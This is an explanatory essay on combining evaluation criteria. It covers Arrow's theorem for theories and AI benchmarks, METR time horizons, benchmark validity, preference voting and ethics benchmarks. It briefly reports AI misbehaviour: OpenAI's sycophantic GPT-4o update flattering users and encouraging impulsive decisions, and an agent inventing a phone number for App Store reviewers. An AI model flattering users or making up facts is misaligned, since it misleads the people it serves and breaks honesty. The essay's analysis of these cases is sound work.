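If shorter times and shorter answers count as better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model beats one of the others on two of the three measures and loses to the other on two, so none is best. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in voting in 1785.

We could avoid the cycle by adding up each model's places, a method named after Jean-Charles de Borda. Each of the three models comes first once, second once and third once, so they tie. But if we remove GPT-3.5, GPT-4 comes first twice and Qwen1.5 only once, so GPT-4 is ahead. The order of these two models therefore depends on whether we include a third, which violates Arrow's conditions.

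The same models illustrate the main step in a standard proof of the theorem. Call a group of criteria *decisive* if the overall ranking must put one model above another whenever every criterion in the group does. All the criteria together are decisive, because the overall ranking has to follow them when they agree. Now suppose that accuracy and time are decisive as a pair. Both put Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, so the overall ranking must as well. That leaves two possibilities:

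- GPT-4 is above GPT-3.5 overall, although only accuracy favours it.
- GPT-4 is not above GPT-3.5 overall. Qwen1.5 must then be above GPT-4, although only time favours it.

In both cases, one criterion has determined the order of two models even though the other two criteria rank them the opposite way. It must do the same whenever the criteria conflict in this way over those two models, because only the criteria's rankings of those two models may affect their order. Arrow's conditions then make that criterion decisive for every pair of models. We can reduce any larger decisive group of criteria in the same way until one criterion determines the whole ranking.

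Treating criteria as voters is also harder to justify than counting people's votes. Many people think every voter should have an equal say, but few would think the length of an answer matters as much as its accuracy. Arrow's theorem still applies if we give accuracy more votes.

### Choosing between scientific theories

In 2011 the philosopher Samir Okasha applied Arrow's theorem to science. Kuhn had argued that scientists judge theories by their accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that reasonable scientists may weigh these criteria differently. He thought there was no uniquely correct way to combine them. Okasha pointed out that the situation might be much worse. If we treat Kuhn's criteria as voters and theories as candidates, no method of choosing theories can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions, as Stegenga puts the result in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*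 (2015).

This would threaten claims of scientific progress whenever a new theory is better on some criteria and worse on others. Okasha looked for a solution like one Sen had found for voting. Arrow allowed a method to use only the order in which each voter ranks the candidates. If we also know how strong each preference is, and can compare those strengths across voters, more methods become available.

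Statisticians already trade off simplicity against accuracy in this way. One common formula, the Akaike information criterion (AIC), scores a model by

> AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

where *k* is the number of adjustable quantities in the model and *L* is the probability that the model gives to the observed data when it fits them as well as it can. A lower score is better. A model with *k* = 3 and ln *L* = −40 scores 86, and a more complicated one with *k* = 5 and ln *L* = −37 scores 84. The more complicated model is better here because its closer fit more than makes up for its extra complexity. The trade-off rate is not arbitrary, since the statistician Hirotugu Akaike derived it from the aim of predicting new data. But the formula covers only two of Kuhn's criteria, and nobody has a comparable formula for fruitfulness.

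Christian List found something similar for welfare in *Multidimensional welfare aggregation*. Under conditions like Arrow's, if we can't sufficiently compare one dimension of welfare with another, a single dimension decides the overall result. If we can compare both people and dimensions well enough, we can use a range of methods to combine them.

Michael Morreau proposed another way for science to avoid Arrow's result. Arrow required a method to work for every combination of rankings. Morreau argued that some combinations are impossible, because a theory could not have been simpler than it is without being a different theory, so a method doesn't need to handle them. Hedden and Nebel reply that we may not know which of two theories is simpler, so we still want a method that works either way. They add that this solution does not apply to everything we want to rank. For instance, a country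 could have had less fair elections and still been the same country.

### Dimensions with different types of scale

Richer measurement helps less if some dimensions are harder to measure than others. On an ordinal scale, such as a ranking of paintings, only the order means anything. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, we can also compare differences, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary. On a ratio scale, such as length, only the unit is arbitrary, so we can say that one thing is twice as long as another. Hedden and Nebel suggest that a single concept may have dimensions of all three types. For example, perhaps we can measure pleasure on a ratio scale, the satisfaction of preferences on an interval scale, and the contemplation of beauty only on an ordinal one.

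We can't add up such scores. Suppose one life contains 10 units of pleasure and a high degree of beauty, and another contains 12 units of pleasure and a medium degree of beauty. If we score high beauty as 3 and medium beauty as 2, the second life is ahead by 14 to 13. If we score high beauty as 10 instead, the order of beauty is the same, but the first life is ahead by 20 to 14. We could treat pleasure as ordinal too, but that would lose information and bring back Arrow's problem.

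The mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya proved that the difficulty is quite general. She considered groups of dimensions with various types of scale, where dimensions in different groups can't be compared. Besides conditions like Arrow's, she required that the ranking not depend on arbitrary choices of numbers, and that it be continuous, meaning that tiny changes in the scores never reverse a clear judgement. Under these conditions, one group must determine the whole ranking, and the other dimensions can't break ties.

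Suppose there are two dimensions, and an earlier state scores 0 on both while a later state scores 1 on the first and −1 on the second. The dimensions have no common unit, so we can multiply the scores on either one by any positive number without affecting the ranking.

- Suppose the later state is better than the earlier one. Then a state that scores 0.001 and −1 must also be better than the earlier one, and so must a state that scores 0.000001 and −1. By continuity, a state that scores 0 and −1 cannot be worse than the earlier one. So losses on the second dimension alone count for nothing.
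- If the later state is worse, the same reasoning shows that gains on the second dimension matter and gains on the first don't, once we reverse the signs.
- The two states can't be equally good. If they were, a state that scored 2 and −0.5 would also be equally good, although it is better than the later state on both dimensions.

Hedden and Nebel think Khmelnitskaya's theorem is harder to escape than Arrow's. Comparing one person's welfare with another's at least makes sense, because both are welfare. But they find it nonsensical to ask whether someone has more knowledge than pleasure, and the comparison is even harder if the two are measured on different types of scale.

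One could give up continuity and let one dimension take priority, with the others only breaking ties. Hedden and Nebel object that this is often too extreme. David Lewis, for example, thought that the laws of nature belong to the system that best balances simplicity with information about the world. The laws would contain only logic if simplicity always came first, and they would list every fact if information did. One could also leave some pairs unranked and rely on dominance, but Hedden and Nebel are sympathetic to the view that comparisons are always complete.

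They instead reject the step of multiplying the scores. A loss of 1 tonne of grain is the same as a loss of 1,000 kilograms, so we should judge it the same way in either unit. A loss of 1,000 tonnes is much larger. If we record only the number 1,000, we can't tell whether someone has changed the unit or far more grain has been lost. Khmelnitskaya's conditions require us to treat both cases alike.

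Hedden and Nebel therefore replace the numbers with the degrees or amounts they represent. We can still require that the choice of unit not affect the ranking. But we no longer have a reason to accept that a state must keep its place in the ranking when its losses actually become a thousand times larger. The same reply works against Arrow's theorem, and it allows for dimensions that we can only put in order. For example, someone could judge that 12 units of pleasure with a medium degree of beauty are exactly as good as 10 units with a high degree, without a unit of beauty.

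They don't claim that this judgement would be correct, and they doubt that any one method suits every concept. Their argument removes a reason to think no overall ranking is possible, but we still need to know how much of one thing is worth how much of another. The Human Development Index already weighs dollars against years of life in this way.

### Ranking AI systems

People who run AI benchmarks also have to combine results from different tasks. *Metritocracy* (2025) reports a recent surge of work that treats benchmarks as voters, including a version of Arrow's theorem by Zhang and Hardt.

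Most benchmarks rank systems by their mean score, which assumes that a point on one task is worth as much as a point on another. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) compared this method with voting rules on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two language understanding benchmarks that were influential at the time. The rules included *Plurality*, which counts the tasks on which a system comes first, and *Copeland*, which they calculated as the number of other systems a system beat on a majority of tasks minus the number it lost to.

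When Rofin and colleagues replaced the mean with voting rules on GLUE, every rule put the same system first, but the order below it varied. The human baseline, a score based on people's answers to the same tasks, rose by up to 13 places. It came second under Plurality because people did best on several tasks. Many systems that had beaten people by mean score therefore ranked below them, although the task results were the same. On SuperGLUE, Plurality and Copeland produced a different winner from the mean.

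Voting rules have their own problems. Rofin and colleagues built each leaderboard one system at a time, in random order, and counted how often a new system changed the ranking of the existing ones. On GLUE, this happened about eight times on average with Borda's method and about three times with Copeland's. It never happened with the mean, because a system's mean depends only on its own scores. Plurality voting left 25 of the 30 systems on GLUE tied with others.

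Gordienko and colleagues ask when the problem that Arrow identified arises. A benchmark doesn't need a method that works for every possible combination of rankings, because its metrics tend to follow patterns. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting produces no cycles among an odd number of voters if their preferences are *single-peaked*. Metrics are single-peaked if the models can be arranged in one line so that each metric ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side.

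For instance, the three metrics ranked three models on questions about human ageing as follows:

| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4-1106 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 |
| Time | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-4-1106 |
| Length | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-1106 |

Each metric has a different winner, but the rankings are single-peaked if we arrange the models in the order GPT-4-1106, GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5. GPT-4-0613 beats both other models on two of the three metrics, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4-1106, so the majority ranking has no cycles. Gordienko and colleagues also study two other patterns that prevent cycles. In the first, the models can be split into two groups so that every metric ranks all of one group above all of the other, though metrics may disagree about which group is better. Each group can then be split again in the same way. In the second, any two metrics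 disagree about at most one pair of models.

They tested all three patterns on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, using 83 groups of models and 42 combinations of metrics. At least one pattern held in every subject for 46.5 per cent of the cases. The patterns are sufficient but not necessary, so majority rankings were consistent more often than this. Within individual subjects, 93.7 per cent of the rankings were consistent, compared with 66.6 per cent when the researchers used random rankings instead. With three metrics, the result depended heavily on which ones they combined:

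| Metrics | Consistent majority rankings |
|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 80.84% |

Much of this consistency comes from metrics that measure nearly the same thing. The accuracy metrics differ only in how strictly a model's answer must match the correct one, so two of them will usually rank models the same way and outvote an efficiency metric. Rankings were less consistent when the metrics measured different things. Gordienko and colleagues searched for cycles like the one in formal logic and found at least one in 51 of the 57 subjects.

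A consistent ranking may also be a poor guide to which model is better. Ranking models by which one wins on the most metrics ignores the size of each difference, so a large gain in accuracy counts for no more than a slightly shorter answer. A new model could rank above an old one because it is faster and gives shorter answers, even if it gets many more questions wrong.

On a different collection of 80 datasets from the OpenML platform, the majority ranking was consistent for only 40. For another 21, one model beat all the others, although there was a cycle among the others. For 18 of the remaining 19, the researchers could narrow the choice to a shortlist of models that each beat every model outside it.

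Gordienko and colleagues recommend publishing such a shortlist when there is no overall winner, and letting users choose from it according to their priorities. All three models tested on formal logic would be on the shortlist. Someone who mainly wants correct answers would choose GPT-4, and someone who mainly wants quick ones would choose Qwen1.5.

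## Do capability scores show that an AI system is better?

A user who picks GPT-4 from such a shortlist because it answers more questions correctly relies on a capability metric. Capability metrics measure which tasks a system can complete, or how hard or long a task it can complete. AI companies publish these numbers when they release a new model, and many readers take a higher number to mean a better model.

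### Time horizons and the Epoch index

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, measures how long a task an AI system can complete. It defines the length of a task by the time a human expert needs, not the time the system takes. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a system's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. METR gives software tasks to people and to AI systems, then fits a curve to the systems' results. In simplified form, the curve is

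> chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the system's 50% horizon, and *b* says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the system has a 50 per cent chance on a 12-hour task, 80 per cent on a 3-hour task and 20 per cent on a 48-hour task. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the system can be trusted with a day's work.

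*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy Lee, 2026) reports that METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. In May 2026 METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

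The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has a record score of 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone, but on software engineering alone it scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. The overall order of Astra and Fable 5.1 therefore depends on how much mathematics counts compared with software engineering.

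Both metrics leave out most of what people mean by "better". A system with a longer horizon can complete harder software tasks, but a better assistant also follows instructions and admits when it is unsure. Whether the system leaves its users better off depends on what they ask it to do. Its effect on the world also depends on who those users are, since a system that finds security holes can help both the people who repair them and the people who break in.

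### The validity of benchmarks

Like a well-being questionnaire, a benchmark needs construct validity, and many benchmarks have little evidence of it. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. According to the summary in *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they measured, or no definition. Slightly under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured what their makers said they did. A missing justification doesn't prove that a benchmark is invalid. Although a test of long division may hardly need a justification, a test of "reasoning" needs one because people disagree about what reasoning is.

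Hanna Wallach and colleagues, whose framework Branford and Kraft also describe, separate four levels between a concept and a number. Applied to mathematical ability, they could look like this:

- **Background concept.** This is everything people mean by "mathematical ability". A software engineer may want to know whether a model calculates accurately in an app, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare it with human thinking.
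- **Systematised concept.** This is the definition chosen for a purpose, such as giving correct answers to secondary-school algebra problems.
- **Measurement instrument.** This is the test itself, for example 500 algebra problems and a rule for marking them.
- **Measurements.** These are the results, such as 430 correct answers.

The levels help locate a mistake. If the 500 problems were in the model's training data, the instrument is faulty and its makers need new problems. If the engineer's app mostly needs statistics, the definition is wrong for her purpose, and adding algebra problems won't help.

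Some scores don't describe the model that people can use. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

Even an honestly obtained score can be hard to interpret as an amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyses METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's usual chart, where each doubling of the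 horizon takes up the same space, doesn't necessarily mean that ability has grown at a steady rate.

Epoch's index also has problems of scale. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a method that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Within weeks, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) pointed to a weakness in how the method handles perfect scores. Many statistical models of ability use the logarithm of the odds of success, which is about 4.6 for a score of 99 per cent, 6.9 for 99.9 per cent and infinite for 100 per cent. Statisticians who use such a model have to replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one, and a small change in the replacement can change the results considerably.

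### Intelligence as a thick concept

Some critics think benchmarks involve value judgements even when their makers avoid all these mistakes. In a 2023 paper, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and Leif Hancox-Li compared machine-learning benchmarks with IQ tests. Scholars of human intelligence have long argued that "intelligence" is a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, and people disagree about which abilities deserve the praise. Someone who designs an intelligence test has to take a side, for instance by including puzzles about rotating shapes and leaving out calming a frightened child. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that designers of AI benchmarks make the same kind of choice. They don't think a value-neutral benchmark is possible or desirable, so they ask designers to consider their values and write them down.

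Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that every benchmark is built on theoretical assumptions about the ability it tests. Researchers then design systems to do well on the benchmark, and gradually come to think of the ability as whatever the benchmark rewards. Kalaitzidis examines a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux and colleagues for AI systems that learn from the world without engineers organising the training. Dupoux and colleagues complain that today's systems learn essentially nothing once people start using them. Kalaitzidis objects that their proposed tests measure only results, so a system that really adjusted to its surroundings could get the same score as one that met the standard in another way.

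Kalaitzidis identifies a reason to doubt some claims about capability, but a theoretical assumption isn't always a value judgement. Two researchers could disagree about whether learning requires feedback from the environment without disagreeing about whether learning is good. A research field does make a value judgement if it treats one kind of learning as the kind worth building. Kalaitzidis also proposes a fair test of his own method, saying researchers should reject it if ordinary benchmarks predict how systems behave in new conditions at least as well as his criteria do.

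Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, want evaluators to state a theory of capability before they interpret a score. They focus more on reliability than on values, but their proposal suggests a reply to Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li. Once someone has stated the theory, others can use it to calculate the same number whether or not they admire the ability, just as people with opposing views on segregation can calculate the same dissimilarity index.

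The choice of theory can change the result. Most AI benchmarks report the average number of correct answers. This fits classical test theory, in which a score is a true level of ability plus random error. Item response theory instead estimates an ability, *θ*, from the particular questions a system got right:

> chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(*aθ* − *d*))

Here *d* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* says how sharply the question separates able systems from weak ones. Suppose four questions all have *d* = 0, and two systems answer two each:

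| System | Questions 1 and 2 (*a* = 2) | Questions 3 and 4 (*a* = 0.5) | Average score | Best estimate of *θ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both right | Both wrong | 50% | 0.86 |
| B | Both wrong | Both right | 50% | −0.86 |

The two systems are equally capable if capability is measured by average score, but A is well ahead under the other theory because it answered the questions that weak systems usually get wrong. Jo and Wilson say that no theory is strictly better than the others, since each makes different assumptions about the tasks and the data. They add that theories developed for people need changes for AI. These theories treat mistakes as random, while an AI system may fail systematically when someone rewords a question.

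We can use a stated theory to infer an ability from answers, but not to choose which abilities to test. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) try to avoid this problem by replacing "intelligence" with generality, which they first define as a system's expected performance across a whole environment of tasks. Their example is robots that play handball, badminton and polo. Suppose one robot scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 at these sports, and another scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. If all three sports are equally common, the first robot averages 0.60 and the second 0.63. If half the matches are handball and the rest are split evenly between the other two sports, the first averages 0.68 and the second 0.60. The ranking depends on the mix of tasks, so someone still has to decide which mix matters, unless a particular user already has a known mix.

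Dhar and colleagues also propose a formula that rewards systems for succeeding consistently up to some level of difficulty and then failing. The formula can't measure improvement by itself. It gives a generality of 1.22 to a system that completes every task up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder, but only 0.24 to one that completes every task up to difficulty 6, although the second system can do everything the first can. Dhar and colleagues can accept this result because they ask only that evaluators include the quantity, but they need something else to determine which system is better.

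The reply from a stated theory is therefore partly right. A score on a fixed set of tasks is descriptive, like a count of red blood cells. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 studies and concluded that no benchmark is neutral, because designing one involves technical and normative decisions. That is compatible with the reply, since people can choose tasks for their own reasons and still count correct answers fairly. A value judgement is harder to avoid when someone calls the count a measure of intelligence or says that a higher count is progress.

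### From capability to benefit

*Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from ordinary work. A computer can mark every task, which limits how open-ended a task can be and reduces the need for "sensible value judgments". The tasks involve no other agents, few require the careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake. The list shows that METR left out much of what makes work valuable to an employer. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace many workers or transform the economy, but this is too strong, because the ability to complete hard software tasks is clearly relevant to both.

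SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark, checks whether a system's changes to a program pass automated tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a news summary, reports that the people who maintain such programs rejected half of the changes that had passed, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. Their standard was fuller than the benchmark's and closer to what the project needed.

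The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. This gap may exist because developers write extra code that nobody needs, because testing and approval hold up releases, or because people take time to find new software. Downloads are a better sign of benefit than lines of code, but an imperfect one, because a person can download a program and regret it, and an improved program can help its existing users without attracting new ones.

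METR studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff answering informal polls estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster to the same degree. If writing code takes a quarter of a project's time, doing it 12 times faster makes the project only about 1.3 times faster.

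METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It based this estimate partly on Anthropic's benchmark index, but warned that the index might overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence from the published report as confidential, so readers can't check it.

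Even if METR's estimate is correct, it measures how fast Anthropic produces more capable models, and people disagree about whether a faster pace is good. Infobae notes that the report appeared after Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development. He could accept that the company had become more productive and still think its models were gaining capabilities too fast.

Some evidence also suggests that systems do less well in real jobs than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the tasks the systems reliably complete there are much shorter than forecasts based on METR's chart suggest, and that the gap has been growing. This evidence is useful because the tasks come from actual work. But people tend to give a system harder tasks as they come to trust it, so its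 success rate at work could stay flat while its abilities rise.

Benchmarks can also understate what a system can do. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that an AI agent may fail a test because it meets a CAPTCHA or because a website limits how often it can connect. They propose giving agents a few long, realistic tasks and studying closely what happens. In their first experiment, an agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, needing help only once, when it could not find login details it had stored. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on developing the app and the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review.

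This is good evidence of a new capability, though from a single run, but it doesn't show that anyone benefited. The agent made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which a good employee would not have done. Kapoor and colleagues warn app stores to prepare for spam, because agents may soon be able to submit apps in large numbers. The same ability could help a charity that can't afford a programmer to build an app, but the spam could make that app harder to find.

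### User preference and expert grading

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by asking people which system is better. On the website LMArena, users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Dhar and colleagues compared its results with those of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles meant to test intelligence, and found that people did not always prefer the models that did better on the puzzles.

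Preference votes express judgements about which model is better, but those judgements differ between voters. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) criticises a chart in which OpenAI compared models by "win rate", because this reduces diverse human judgements to a single number. Suppose two thirds of voters are beginners and one third are experts. If 80 per cent of the beginners prefer a new model but only 20 per cent of the experts do, the new model wins 60 per cent of the votes. It would win the same share if 60 per cent of each group preferred it, but then an expert would have much more reason to switch to it.

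In April 2025 OpenAI found that users can prefer a version that is worse for them. It had trained an update of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. The update did well on OpenAI's usual tests, and users who tried it before its release seemed to like it, but a few expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April, and within days people were sharing examples of the model praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. The company said the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and encouraging their anger and impulsive decisions.

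Many users objected to the update once they saw what the model was doing, so we can't simply say that it was better by the standard of user preference and worse by OpenAI's. The ratings recorded how people felt just after reading an answer. Someone who is told that his business plan is brilliant may feel quite differently about the answer after he loses his savings. On Railton's account of what is good for a person, the ratings that matter are those people would give if they were fully informed. Quick votes are closest to those ratings when users can easily tell whether an answer worked, as when a recipe fails or a program crashes.

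Experts can often see faults that users miss. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced GDPval, a test made up of tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals compare an AI system's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which. At first, they judged the best model's work at least as good as the human's in just under half of the comparisons. By December, OpenAI reported about 71 per cent for GPT-5.2. These figures count ties as well as wins, and they don't measure how bad the failures were. Kapoor and colleagues add that people now commonly report results from a version of GDPval marked by another AI model. That is cheaper, but experts no longer judge each piece of work.

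METR's more recent results, from its November 2026 update, are less favorable. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the same models' time horizons kept growing exponentially on tasks that a computer can mark.

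The difference probably arises because companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. This works well when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and less well when people need months to find out whether an idea was good. The METR researchers judged usefulness for their own work, so other experts might have been more generous. But being useful to the people who need it is much closer to what "better" means than passing an automated test is, and the models had made little visible progress by that standard.

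### Capability as a proxy for value

There is still a good case for using capability scores as a rough guide to value. A system that can't complete a task can't help anyone who needs it done. If a new system can do everything the old one could and more, at the same price and just as safely, it is at least as good even for a user who doesn't want the new abilities, because that user can ignore them. People also choose many benchmark tasks because somebody wants them done, so a higher score often means a system can meet more people's needs. This resembles Crawford's premise that gains in capability lead, on the whole, to gains in outcomes.

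The guide fails when success rises along with something the score leaves out. Imagine that a small firm uses an AI system to process invoices. A correct invoice saves the firm £1, an obvious failure costs nothing because an employee does the work instead, and a mistake that nobody notices costs £10. For 100 invoices, the results might be:

| | Correct | Obvious failures | Unnoticed mistakes | Value to the firm |
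|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 70 | 28 | 2 | £50 |
| New system | 85 | 5 | 10 | −£15 |

The new system would score much higher on a benchmark that counts correct answers, but the firm has gone from gaining £50 to losing £15. Kapoor and colleagues mention a similar problem in medicine. A model that always guesses scores higher on multiple-choice questions than one that sometimes declines to answer, but a doctor may need to know when the model is guessing. A benchmark could deduct marks for wrong answers, but its makers would have to decide how many, and the right deduction probably differs between invoices and diagnoses.

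Capability is also a poor guide when a system affects people other than its users. The argument that users can ignore abilities they don't want does not apply to someone whom a user defrauds, and it fails even for users if the system may use abilities they never asked for. The more a system acts without supervision, the more its value depends on what it does with its abilities, as well as on the abilities themselves.

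### Profiles instead of a single score

A user who knows which abilities she needs could choose a system better from separate scores for each ability than from one overall score. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, begin by pointing out that an average score is a poor guide to performance on individual tasks. For example, the model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, but we can infer little from this about whether it will solve any particular one, even if we know that the problem is very easy or very hard.

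Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales for rating what a task demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, and understanding what other people think. Ratings run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. They had a language model rate 16,108 questions on every scale and checked its ratings against people's. They tested 15 language models on the questions to find how high a level each could manage on each scale.

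With four abilities, for example, we might describe a model's levels as 1, 2, 4, 2 and a task's demands as 0, 4, 1, 0. The model should fail, because the task demands level 4 on the second ability and the model is only at level 2. Its strength in the third ability doesn't help. We would miss this if we compared averages, because the model's average (2.25) is higher than the task's (1.25).

The scales also separate difficulty from quantity. A benchmark can look harder because each question contains ten sums and earns a mark only if all ten are right. A model that gets 95 per cent of single sums right would score about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰) on it, although the model is no worse at arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues call this amalgamation and record it on a separate scale. They found that many benchmarks missed part of the ability they were supposed to test or depended on other abilities too.

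The profiles predicted success on individual questions better than the alternatives tested, especially for new tasks and benchmarks. This is evidence that the profiles measure something real, and it is the kind of prediction Kalaitzidis asks for. The models tested are now old, but the scales have no upper limit, so researchers can apply them to newer models.

A profile shows in which respects a model has improved. But when one model is ahead on reasoning and another on knowledge, the user still has to decide which matters more for her purpose. The clinic that translates patient leaflets could rate its leaflets on the same scales to see which model is likely to translate them correctly. It would then have to weigh the harm from the remaining errors against the wages of the employee who used to check the leaflets.

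## Can the ethical quality of an AI system be scored?

The clinic has to weigh harm to patients against an employee's wages, which is partly a moral question. People also ask AI systems for moral advice. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that users see the systems' moral expertise as comparable to that of expert ethicists. Researchers have built benchmarks to test how ethical the systems are, but some philosophers think no benchmark could do this.

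### The argument against ethics benchmarks

In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni, a philosopher and an AI researcher, argue roughly as follows:

1. A benchmark is a dataset together with a metric for scoring a system's answers.
2. The metric needs correct answers to compare them with, which AI researchers call the ground truth.
3. A benchmark of how ethical a system is would therefore need correct answers to moral questions.
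4. Ethics supplies no agreed correct answers, and philosophers dispute whether moral claims can be true at all.
5. So no benchmark can measure how ethical a system is.

LaCroix and Luccioni object that researchers who build ethics benchmarks take moral realism for granted. Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts, which don't depend on what anyone thinks. LaCroix and Luccioni don't claim that this view is false, but if it is, there are no such facts for a benchmark's answers to match. For example, if moral claims only express feelings, the best possible benchmark would measure agreement with people's feelings.

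LaCroix and Luccioni think that benchmarks would fail even if moral realism is true, because no dataset can completely cover the "long tail" of rare situations. A chess program can at worst lose the game in an unfamiliar position, but a system that advises patients or drives a car could do serious harm in a case nobody tested.

High scores still measure something, though this is a good reason to be careful with them. Suppose a system gives no harmful answers to 1,000 test questions, chosen at random from those people actually ask. We can then be 95 per cent confident that it answers fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such questions harmfully. Over ten million questions, that could still mean up to about 30,000 harmful answers. We have learned something from the test, though perhaps not enough for a system that so many people use. Driving tests also leave out most situations, but they are still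 evidence of how well people drive.

### Moral dilemmas as tests

LaCroix and Luccioni especially object to using moral dilemmas as tests. In the best-known dilemmas, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, you can stop it only by pushing a heavy person off a footbridge into its path. Most people say they would divert the trolley but not push anyone. Some utilitarians would do both, because five deaths are worse than one. A follower of Kant would at least refuse to push, because pushing uses a person merely as a means.

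Philosophers use trolley cases to bring out conflicts between moral theories and intuitions. LaCroix and Luccioni say the cases are therefore designed to have no right answer, yet some AI researchers have proposed them as benchmarks of ethical performance. Even a utilitarian, who might reply that the right answer is to save the five, should want a different test, because a system could answer every trolley question as she would and still lie to its users or reveal their medical records.

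The Moral Machine, an online survey published in 2018, asked people to choose between two outcomes of an unavoidable self-driving car crash, such as killing passengers or pedestrians, the young or the old, or people of higher or lower social status. Someone could turn the results into a benchmark by scoring a car on how often it makes the most popular choice.

LaCroix and Luccioni point out that this score would measure agreement with the people who took the survey. If most of them would save a company director before a homeless man, a car would score higher for doing the same. To call that car more ethical, we would have to infer what ought to happen from what people say they want, a step Hume questioned. The researchers who ran the survey presented it as descriptive, but some of them have also used the data to propose a voting system for ethical decisions.

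### Speaking of values instead

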